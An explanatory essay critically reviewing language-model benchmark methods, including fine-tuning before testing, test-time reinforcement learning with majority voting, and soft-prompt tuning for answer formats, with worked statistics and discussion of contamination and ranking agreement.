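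With only two benchmarks, each model would be a point on a plot, with one score on each axis. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, and its share of the variance is the part of the total spread that lies along that direction. If the points formed a perfect line, the share would be 100%, and a single number for each model would be enough to work out both of its scores. The same method works with 24 benchmarks. When the first component dominates,

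score of model j on benchmark i ≈ mᵢ + bᵢ · gⱼ

Here mᵢ is the average score on benchmark i, gⱼ is model j's position along the first component, and bᵢ is how steeply scores on benchmark i rise with g.

| Share of variance on the first component | Direct evaluation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 70% | 86% |
| Qwen | 74% | 93% |
| Gemma | 58% | 92% |
| Llama | 69% | 90% |
| Pythia | 61% | 89% |
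| Yi | 48% | 67% |

The second component's share fell from 13% to 7%. Within the Qwen family, one number per model accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, so Zhang and colleagues call the table "essentially rank one".

The 70% share in direct evaluation already implies that the benchmarks have a lot in common. If all 24 benchmarks had the same spread of scores and every pair had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be (1 + 23r) / 24. A share of 70% would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.69, and the 86% share after fine-tuning to about 0.85.

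Other researchers had interpreted the smaller components in direct evaluation as more specific abilities, such as reasoning or coding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these components may partly reflect which tasks a model had been trained on, and the drop in the components' share after fine-tuning supports this. But the 24 benchmarks include no coding tests and only two in mathematics, so a component for coding could not appear. The result shows that one number is nearly enough to summarise a model's performance on *these* tests, most of which ask for short answers.

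The first component rises with pretraining compute. This allows a few comparisons between older and newer models, although the researchers did not estimate a recency gap. The table uses their compute figures and the models' positions on the first component after fine-tuning.

| Base model | Pretraining compute (operations) | Place out of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B (older) | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 46th |
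| Qwen 1.5 0.5B (newer) | 8.9 × 10²¹ | 52nd |
| Pythia 12B (older) | 2.2 × 10²² | 39th |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B (newer) | 2.6 × 10²² | 41st |
| Gemma 2 2B (newer) | 3.1 × 10²² | 31st |

Both Pythia models ranked above Qwen 1.5 models that had used somewhat more compute. This fits the finding that newer models' lead at equal compute disappears after fine-tuning, and extends it to a much wider set of tests. Gemma 2 2B is a clear exception, ranking eight places above Pythia 12B with less than 1.5 times as much compute. Five models are too few to settle the question, and the Qwen models are far smaller than the Pythia models that outranked them. Still, the list gives no sign that newer models are generally much better for their compute.

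### Models of the same size

The largest model is 200 times the size of the smallest. If fine-tuning makes the larger model win nearly every time, the rankings will agree but will mostly be predictable from parameter counts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by calculating τ separately for models of similar size.

| Parameters | τ, direct evaluation | τ, after fine-tuning | Model pairs in the same order after fine-tuning |
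|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 | 83% |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 | 78% |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 | 72% |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 | 88% |

Fine-tuning improved agreement between benchmarks in every size band, though by very little for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Agreement stayed low among the larger models. When one model of 7 to 8 billion parameters beats another on one benchmark, it also wins on a second benchmark 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

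This matters because people mostly choose between models of similar size. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* compares parameter counts to weight classes and advises readers to stay within one class, since bigger models usually do better but cost more to run. Even after train-before-test, the ranking of 7-billion-parameter models on one benchmark poorly predicts their ranking on another.

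Zhang and colleagues reply that lower agreement is expected, because potential depends strongly on pretraining compute and comparing only models of the same size removes the main difference between them. They are right about the statistics, since any two measures agree less when the things measured are so alike that small errors decide the order. But their explanation also implies that scale produces much of the agreement. They argue that evaluators could offset the extra compute needed for fine-tuning by using fewer benchmarks, since rankings carry over from one to another. That is reasonable for comparing a 1-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, but it would be risky for choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models.

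The low numbers could mean that similar models have different strengths, or only that their scores are too close to separate. Judging by the models' names, the band from 7 to 8 billion parameters contains four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. A base model and its tuned version may well end up nearly equal after the same fine-tuning, in which case noise would decide which ranks higher. The researchers could check this by counting insignificant differences as ties within each band, as they did for the full set. They could also rank the models by compute alone. If that ranking agreed with the benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks agree with each other, then fine-tuning would mainly make the effect of scale visible.

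The models differed just as much in size before fine-tuning, when τ was 0.52, so scale can't be the whole explanation. Something had been obscuring its effect, and the Pythia family shows what that may have been.

Within Pythia, average agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.88, the largest increase of any family. But its developers trained all eight models on almost the same text, so the models can't have had very different kinds of preparation. They all lacked preparation. When all the models in a family score close to chance, their order is a matter of luck, and a 12-billion-parameter model may finish behind one with 70 million. Fine-tuning raised the larger models above chance, and the order by size appeared. So part of the improvement from 0.52 to 0.76 probably comes from getting meaningful scores from weak models, and only part from cancelling unfair advantages. Both effects are useful, but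 only the second supports the idea that unequal practice causes benchmarks to rank models differently.

In the Yi family, by contrast, train-before-test raised ranking agreement only from 0.25 to 0.30. Zhang and colleagues point out that all seven Yi models used similar amounts of compute.

### Omitted benchmarks and unchanged scores

The study excluded 13 of the 37 suitable benchmarks. Seven required models to write longer answers, which makes testing slow, and were too hard for small models such as GPT-2. The researchers dropped the other six because of what they call anomalies.

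On five of these, including MedQA (medical exam questions) and LogiQA (logic problems), more than 20% of the models did not improve with fine-tuning. Most of those models had fewer than 500 million parameters. The sixth was PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. In direct evaluation, its model ranking was negatively correlated with those of 23 of the 24 other benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to an unusual prompt in the evaluation program.

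Dropping PAWS probably made direct evaluation look better than it otherwise would have, so it doesn't help the paper's case. The other five are a more serious problem. They are the benchmarks on which train-before-test worked worst, and a study of whether it works should preferably include them. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Adding five benchmarks to 24 creates 130 new pairs. If average agreement after fine-tuning on the new pairs were only 0.50, the overall average would be

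(276 × 0.76 + 130 × 0.50) / 406 = 0.68

This is lower than 0.76 but well above 0.52. To bring the average down to 0.52, the new pairs would have to show almost no agreement. The selection may therefore have inflated the result, but it is very unlikely to account for all of it.

Some models also failed to improve on the remaining benchmarks, so the researchers reported their scores from before fine-tuning. They describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to models under 500 million parameters, which scored near chance both before and after fine-tuning. They add that the training sets are public, so a model may already have trained on one during pretraining and have little left to gain.

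Keeping the better score makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model can achieve, because nobody would deploy a version that fine-tuning had made worse. It is less consistent with giving every model the same treatment. It also hides failures like those in the 56-model study, where several newer models did worse after fine-tuning until the researchers lowered the learning rate. The final rankings don't distinguish a model that had nothing more to learn from one that the chosen settings didn't suit.

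The benchmarks are old, too. In the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues note that most of the study's benchmarks appeared before 2022 and that recent benchmarks seldom come with training data. None of the benchmarks in the study requires a model to write software or use tools over many steps. In the final version, they recommend that designers of new benchmarks supply training data again.

### From equal preparation to model potential

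Zhang and colleagues first posted the paper on 7 July 2025 and revised it that October. They changed the method's stated purpose across versions.

Zhang and colleagues first presented train-before-test mainly as a correction. Models are unequally prepared for a test, so an evaluator should prepare them equally, and in the abstract they recommended making the procedure "a default component of LLM benchmarking". In an abstract in the 2025 listings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they put more weight on a new concept, model potential, which they define as the performance a model can achieve after task-specific fine-tuning. They propose "a fundamental shift in evaluation methodology", from measuring models as released to measuring their potential.

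The final version makes more modest claims. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, lists a talk on it for 25 April 2026 in *Oral Session 6D LLMs*. In the ICLR abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that direct evaluation "remains useful" for judging whether a model is ready to deploy, and call train-before-test a "complementary lens". They also replaced the earlier version's promise of "regret-free model selection" with "reliable model selection". The main experiments hardly changed, apart from the search over learning rates, but the researchers added several checks, including the tests with five examples in the prompt and the separate τ values for size bands and model families.

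The two aims need different evidence. To claim that the method corrects for unequal preparation, the researchers have to show that fine-tuning removes advantages gained from practice and leaves real differences intact. The claim about potential is easier to defend, because someone who plans to fine-tune a model can check how well it does after fine-tuning. The final paper still makes some of the first claim, since it describes equal preparation as the goal and attributes the extra variety in direct rankings to differences in what the models trained on. Whether closer agreement between rankings makes them more valid is a separate question.

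The paper names three situations in which potential matters most: choosing between checkpoints partway through pretraining, choosing a base model for instruction tuning, and adapting a model to a specialised field. It also answers the objection that a buyer could pick a benchmark close to the intended use, arguing that benchmarks supposedly testing the same skill rank models differently in direct evaluation, that no benchmark matches a real application exactly, and that companies often adapt models before using them anyway. The jump in agreement within categories supports the first point well. The results within size bands weaken the second, since among similar models a ranking may not carry over to the application even after fine-tuning.

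### The LM-Harmony leaderboard

The researchers turned *train-before-test* into a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, LM-Harmony. In its introduction, they compare a weaker student who crammed for an exam with a stronger one who arrived underprepared, and argue that most existing leaderboards reward the first. They offer the ranking to people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data, saying it is "much more likely to generalize to your workload" than an ordinary one.

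That description is fair for models of very different sizes, but it is too strong for two models of 7 billion parameters, given the 64% agreement between benchmarks in that size range.

The code is also public. The research group's project page, socialfoundations' *LM-Harmony*, lists the same 61 models and 24 tasks as the paper. Users can run the procedure on other models hosted by Hugging Face, and on any benchmark in the evaluation program's library that includes a training set. The page still says the rankings reveal each model's "true general capabilities", a stronger claim than the final paper makes.

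All 61 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. Models that run only on a company's own servers, including many of the most widely used, are missing because some providers don't make fine-tuning easy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that "the problem is with the model provider", and they hope rankings like theirs will encourage companies to open their models to fine-tuning.

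## Reinforcement learning on the test questions: base models against reasoning models

Many reasoning benchmarks lack the training examples that Zhang and colleagues relied on. AIME, an American school mathematics competition also used as a benchmark, has 30 questions a year and no official training set, so anyone fine-tuning models for it has to choose another set of problems. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (March 2026), Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel of the Technical University of Munich instead train each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

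They used this procedure to compare base models with reasoning models, which developers have tuned to work through a problem in writing before answering. Each reasoning model is a tuned version of the base model it is compared with, so the two share the same pretraining. The comparison can show what the later tuning added, but it can't measure the recency gap. The gap between base and reasoning models could disappear while the recency gap remained, or the reverse.

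### One labelled example, then a vote

In reinforcement learning a model has no written solutions to copy. It produces several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Wang and Heckel use a common algorithm called GRPO, which judges each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

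Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the first stage, the model trains repeatedly on a single question with a known answer. For MATH-500, Wang and Heckel took this question from the benchmark's easiest difficulty level. One easy problem can teach the model what kind of response earns a reward, such as a final answer in a box where the scoring program will find it, but very little mathematics. In the second stage, the model trains on the remaining test questions. The correct answers stay hidden, and the model's own most common answer to each question is treated as correct.

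In an invented example, a model is asked what a jacket cost before a 20% discount reduced its price to 80 euros. Its eight sampled answers are 100, 96, 100, 100, 64, 100, 96 and 100. The rewards average 5/8 = 0.625, with a standard deviation of 0.484.

| Answer | Times given | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = 0.77 |
| 96 | 2 | 0 | (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29 |
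| 64 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |

The training makes the right answer, 100, more likely. If the model had answered 96 five times and 100 twice, the same calculation would have trained it towards the wrong answer. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Each round of training on a wrong majority also gives that answer more votes in the next round.

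Wang and Heckel sampled 32 answers per question instead of eight and trained for 300 steps of four questions each. On MATH-500, that is about 2.4 passes through the test and 38,400 sampled answers. They acknowledge that voting doesn't suit code generation, where agreement between sampled programs is a poor sign that they are correct.

### The case against supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce written solutions, so its score afterwards depends on whose solutions the evaluator picks. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16%. With their own procedure, which uses a single labelled example, accuracy varied by less than 1% across three random choices of that example.

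The two figures aren't really comparable, because the larger one comes from switching between datasets and the smaller one from drawing different examples from the same benchmark. A matching test would draw several random samples of 1,000 from one dataset, and the scores would probably agree much better. A thousand examples is also far fewer than the 600,000 that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for GSM8K. But when a benchmark has no training set, the evaluator has no neutral way to choose one, so avoiding that choice is a real advantage.

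The procedure also took less time than supervised fine-tuning in the one case that Wang and Heckel timed, a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Direct evaluation took 19 minutes, the two stages plus scoring took 126 minutes, and supervised fine-tuning plus scoring took more than 10 hours. The saving shrinks with more benchmarks because an evaluator has to repeat the reinforcement learning for each one, but can test a single fine-tuned model on several, as in the 56-model study.

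To check that the procedure has the same effect as supervised fine-tuning, they ranked models on GSM8K and on MathQA. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Zhang and colleagues had also found that rankings came to agree.

### A lead of 27 points

For the main experiment, Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a range of variants that other groups had tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the variants led the base model by 27.07 points on average. After every model had gone through both stages, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several variants. They found a similarly small average gap at 1.5 billion parameters and across MATH-500, OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad-level problems) and two years of AIME.

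However, the 27 points were never a good estimate of the lead under direct evaluation. Wang and Heckel took the base model's score from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), in which Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the model with several kinds of prompt.

| Prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Average of five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation format of DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
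| Qwen's own conversation format | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| The question alone | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The same base model, with no further training, scores from 0 to 69 depending on the text around the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar format. If so, its base score already reflects a good deal of practice at answering questions.

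Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many of these models using the same software throughout and settings tuned for each model. On MATH-500 the base model scored 64.3, and four of the variants in Wang and Heckel's comparison scored between 76.5 and 82.9, an average lead of 14.6 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem when they reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Most reported too low a score for the starting model, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the starting model did when properly tested.

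So a good part of the 27 points probably reflects poor prompting of the base model, which a better prompt would fix without training. This fits Wang and Heckel's view that the published lead is largely an artefact. It also means the fall from 27 points to almost nothing overstates the effect of their procedure, because the "before" scores come from many papers with different set-ups, while the "after" scores come from a single set-up.

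Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead of the base model. DeepSeek made it by training the Qwen model on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Wang and Heckel probably understate its advantage because they cut off answers at 3,072 tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that short limits hurt models of this kind, which write long answers. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 94.1 on MATH-500.

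The change is even larger for Llama. The base model is a 3-billion-parameter Llama with extra pretraining on mathematics, and Liu and colleagues trained Oat-Zero-3B from it with reinforcement learning.

| | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after both stages | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.52 | 0.1 | 9.59 |
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0 | 46.27 | 14.7 | 12.53 |
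| Lead | 49.4 | 5.75 | 14.6 | 2.94 |

A model that can reach 40% after so little training knew more mathematics than its score of 0.6% suggested. But the tuned version kept a lead. On OlympiadBench it still solved almost a third more problems than the base model.

### Clinical diagnosis

MIMIC-CDM is a benchmark of clinical cases in which the model must identify which of four conditions a patient has, using the patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and imaging reports. It has no training set, and licensed clinicians would have to write one. Wang and Heckel used four labelled cases, one for each condition, and then trained on the remaining unlabelled cases.

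Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a version tuned for medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored about the same as the benchmark's human doctors. Wang and Heckel gave the models all the information at once and had another model summarise the longest reports. They did not test the benchmark's harder version, in which the model must decide which examinations to request.

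This benchmark also shows why the first stage matters. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Once appendicitis wins most of the votes, answering "appendicitis" every time earns full reward. The model's accuracy was 25.0%, as expected from getting every case of one condition right and every case of the other three wrong. An evaluator who saw only that score could easily conclude that the model knew no medicine.

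### Revealing ability or repeating the training

Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the published gains are "artifacts of task familiarity" and not better reasoning. The disappearance of the variants' lead can't establish this alone, because the procedure gives the base model reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is roughly what most of the variants had already had. The base model should catch up, and the variants should gain little more, whether such training improves reasoning or teaches only the answer format.

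Earlier work had tested each half of the procedure separately. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including some that were deliberately useless. The paper's first abstract reported these gains on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to one training question | 26.0 |
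| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from feedback on its answers. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far each update can change the model, which tends to amplify whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as computer code, without running it, and does better when it writes code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

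For this model on this test, most of the improvement from reinforcement learning seems to come from drawing out an existing habit. A prompt can do something similar. Liu and colleagues found that dropping Qwen's conversation format added 18.4 points, and Shao's group found in a companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that one odd prompt added 19.4. These results support Wang and Heckel's reading, but only for Qwen, since random rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

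Results on unfamiliar tasks are much less favourable to it. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards across several kinds of problem. The figures are points gained or lost by the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. SynLogic has 35 types of synthetic puzzle, and Operation is a set of reasoning problems on which Qwen was already capable.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Operation | SynLogic | BBH |
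|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +30.2 | +55.2 | +41.1 | +17.5 |
| Majority answer | +28.6 | +29.2 | +1.3 | −11.6 |
| Random | +16.7 | +26.4 | +8.7 | −12.5 |

On SynLogic, training with correct rewards raised the model's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while voting raised it only to 2.8%. An evaluator who prepared the base model by voting would find the model trained with correct rewards about 40 points ahead. Training with correct answers may have taught the model to solve the puzzles, or voting may have failed to bring out what it could already do. So a lead that remains after this procedure is ambiguous, as is one that disappears. Wang and Heckel's first stage might help, though one example would show the model only one of the 35 puzzle types.

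### The split-half check and what it leaves out

A model trained on test questions might memorise its own answers to them. Wang and Heckel checked for this by training 11 models, with at most 3 billion parameters each, on a random 250 of the MATH-500 questions and testing them on the other 250. Scores on the two halves matched almost perfectly and were only slightly lower on the unseen half.

This is good evidence that the models weren't just memorising particular answers. It doesn't distinguish learning the format from learning mathematics, since both would carry over to the other half. Wang and Heckel also used a learning rate five times lower than in the main experiment, which makes memorisation less likely than it was there. Both halves come from the same old benchmark, so the check would not reveal whether the test questions were in the pretraining data.

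Qwen was very probably trained on some of the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It often gave the right answer too, although it had been given only part of the question. On AIME, it completed 20% of the 2024 questions but none of the 2025 questions, which were published after the model was released.

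The base model and its variants share this contamination, so it can't explain why the variants initially led, but it could help explain why the lead vanished. A remembered answer is likely to win the vote, and two models that can both recall the answers will score similarly even if one reasons better. Hochlehnert and colleagues' results show how much a test's age can matter.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
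|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| LIMR (reinforcement learning) | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 52.3 | 39.0 |

The two variants trained with reinforcement learning gained seven to ten points on the older questions and nothing on the newer ones. The distilled model was far ahead on both. Each year has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little, but the contrast between the rows is clear. Wang and Heckel trained on the two years together. Repeating the comparison on questions published after all the models were released would test their claim better.

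Researchers still disagree about whether contamination also explains the gains from random rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only correct rewards produced steady improvement when Qwen was trained on freshly generated arithmetic, and the paper concluded that contamination explained the gains from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* reports evidence against this, since random rewards worked on Operation, where it found no sign of leaked questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, treats the question as open and notes that the experiments differ in prompts, models and settings.

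### What reinforcement learning adds

If reinforcement learning never gives a model new abilities, then a base model that catches up after a little of it was equally able all along. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this view. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k for k attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of

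1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ = 99.4%.

Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark, by about 9 points at 128 attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model on one mathematics test. Yue and colleagues infer that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the base model's working for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one properly reasoned attempt for 24 of 25. A distilled model beat its base at every number of attempts, which fits the advantage that DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept in Wang and Heckel's comparison.

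Work from 2026 has weakened the general conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even when the model gains the ability to solve new problems. A few of these gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and then a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training. A second result in the paper is harder to attribute to luck, because training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

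*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports higher pass@256, for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. In its method, a teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the gain may be due to distillation.

A new ability is also harder to distinguish from a more reliable old one than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes new successes to more reliable individual steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 36%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but for most purposes it can now solve a problem that it couldn't before. A base model that would eventually find the answer is of little use to someone who needs it on the first attempt.

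Wang and Heckel's results are therefore best read as a finding about particular training recipes. On mathematics that Qwen2.5-Math was already good at, several published methods added little beyond what one labelled example and a vote could achieve, which is a serious criticism of those methods. The results are much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can't yet do, and no evidence about the far larger training runs at the leading companies.

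### Older models and the vote

The procedure needs no training set, which is also an advantage when comparing generations of base models, but older models are the most likely to lack the minimum competence that voting requires. Wang and Heckel did not estimate a recency gap, but there is indirect evidence that the procedure would favour newer models.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The earlier one came from the end of main pretraining, and the later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens, about 0.13% of the earlier total, from a mixture with more task-focused material. On synthetic mathematics problems, the earlier checkpoint scored 2.5% and the later one 13.5%. Mao and colleagues then trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had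 written the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5.

A little practice late in pretraining had made the model much more responsive to training without correct answers. Majority votes carry more information than random rewards, so the difference may be smaller under Wang and Heckel's procedure. But if it is in the same direction, a newer model pretrained on a lot of task material would gain more from the vote than an older one without it, and the procedure would widen the gap that train-before-test is supposed to remove. Where a suitable training set exists, supervised fine-tuning, which shows every model the correct answers, is safer for comparing older and newer models.

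## Short soft prompts that teach the answer format

A base model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because its answer isn't in the format the scoring program expects. Ordinary fine-tuning corrects this, but it may also teach the model how to do the task, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from formatting. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) propose a much smaller amount of training that is meant to teach only the format. They tested it on seven models and seven datasets.

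The work came out in June 2026 from Aleph Alpha, a German language model developer. Erkan also explains it in a blog post of the same title, with charts that approximately reconstruct the paper's results.

### Ten vectors in front of a frozen model

A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the question. Unlike the vectors of a written prompt, they need not correspond to actual tokens. Training adjusts these vectors to make the model more likely to produce the answers in the training examples, without changing any of the model's own parameters.

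Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the method at Google so that one copy of a large model could serve many tasks. The number of values to train is the number of vectors multiplied by their length. Erkan and colleagues use ten vectors. At 4,096 numbers each, a common length in models with 7 billion parameters, that gives

10 × 4,096 = 40,960 numbers, or about 0.0006% of 7 billion.

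This is less than the LoRA correction Zhang and colleagues would have learned for a single matrix of that width. Training takes 80 steps of eight examples each, or about 640 examples from the benchmark's training set. According to Erkan, this takes about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) had already used soft prompts to test models for social bias, partly because the evaluator's choice of words then can't influence the result. That is a benefit, given how much the prompt alone changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. But the evaluator still has to choose the training examples and decide when to stop training.

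### A correct answer marked wrong

Erkan illustrates the problem with a question from GSM8K. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. The answer is 16, which the model should write as "#### 16" for the scorer.

The base model calculates that two dozen is 24, that Kyle has 48 and that Leigh has 48 / 3 = 16. But it doesn't write "####" before the answer or stop there. It repeats the question, answers 8, explains this with the same calculation that gives 16, and starts the question a third time. The scorer marks the response wrong. With the soft prompt, the model does the same three calculations, writes "#### 16" and stops.

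A better scorer could have extracted this answer, for instance by taking the last number before the repeated question. Such fixes are less reliable when a response contains several candidate answers or extra reasoning, which is why Erkan considers them inadequate for open-ended tasks. Many graders don't include them. The grader described in *RLPE* (2026), a paper on training language models to write prompts, looks for a final line in one exact wording. If that line is missing, it checks only the first line of the reply and usually misses the answer. An instruction-tuned model can be told to end with the required line, but a base model often doesn't follow that instruction.

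### Knowledge accuracy and format-following accuracy

Erkan and colleagues scored each model in two ways to check that the soft prompt teaches only the answer format. Knowledge accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, regardless of format. Format-following accuracy is the share of responses in the expected format, whether or not the answer is correct.

| | Tasks with listed options | Open-ended tasks |
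|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | The option with its letter, such as "A. Berlin" | A number after hash marks, a short phrase or LaTeX |
| Knowledge accuracy | The evaluator takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability | Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response |
| Format-following accuracy | The response must match one of the options exactly | Qwen3-32B checks the format |
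| Format learned after | About 40 steps | About 80 steps |

During training, format-following rose to 90–100% while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Erkan takes this as a sign that the soft prompt brings out knowledge already in the model without adding any.

If knowing the answer and following the format are independent, a model's ordinary benchmark score is roughly the share of questions it knows multiplied by the share of the time it follows the format. A model that knows 60% of the answers would score 6% if it followed the format 10% of the time, and 57% if it followed it 95% of the time. Even when models usually follow the format, small differences in how often they do so can change their ranking. A model that knows 60% of the answers and follows the format 90% of the time would score 54%, below one that knows 57% and always follows the format.

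The evidence that knowledge stayed flat is strongest for tasks with listed options, where the measurement needs no AI judge. On open-ended tasks it depends on Qwen3-32B, and the rule that an answer may appear *anywhere* in the response is generous to a model that rambles. The seashell response contains both 16 and 8, so it should pass. Imagine a base model that is right 40% of the time and makes three independent attempts at each question before it runs out of space. At least one attempt will be right in

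1 − 0.6³ = 78%

of cases. If training taught this model to answer once and stop, and also raised its accuracy on that single answer to 78%, knowledge accuracy would look flat even though the model had become much better at the task. Real attempts within one response tend to resemble each other, so the distortion would be smaller. But it goes in the direction that would hide a gain in ability.

The judge can also make ordinary mistakes, such as accepting a correct number that the model reached only as an intermediate step, or missing the answer in a long reply. Erkan and colleagues designed the judge's instructions using examples that people had checked, which should catch the more obvious failures.

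*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) shows how much instructions can matter. It had open models rate the toxicity of chatbot replies and measured their agreement with human annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Qwen 3.5 9B scored −0.40 with a short task description and 0.76 with the longer guideline that the annotators had used. Looking for a 16 in a page of arithmetic requires far less judgement than rating toxicity, so errors of that size are unlikely here.

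If the judge works, it is unclear why the soft prompt is needed. Knowledge accuracy is the same before and after training, so an evaluator could measure it by applying the judge to the untrained base model. If the judge is too unreliable for that, it is also weak evidence that the soft prompt adds no knowledge. The best reply is probably that human checks and a judge model are worth the effort once, to validate the procedure, and afterwards an evaluator can use a simpler exact-match scorer on each new model.

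### Could a soft prompt teach more than the format?

Erkan attributes the flat knowledge accuracy to using only ten vectors and 80 steps. The number of steps probably matters more. Lester and colleagues found that a single vector worked well in their largest model, which had 11 billion parameters, so ten vectors are not necessarily too restrictive. Their standard set-up used 100 vectors and 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 960,000 examples counting repeats, 1,500 times as many as in the short version. With this much training, the soft prompt matched full fine-tuning of the largest model on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. It evidently taught the model a good deal about the tasks as well as the answer format.

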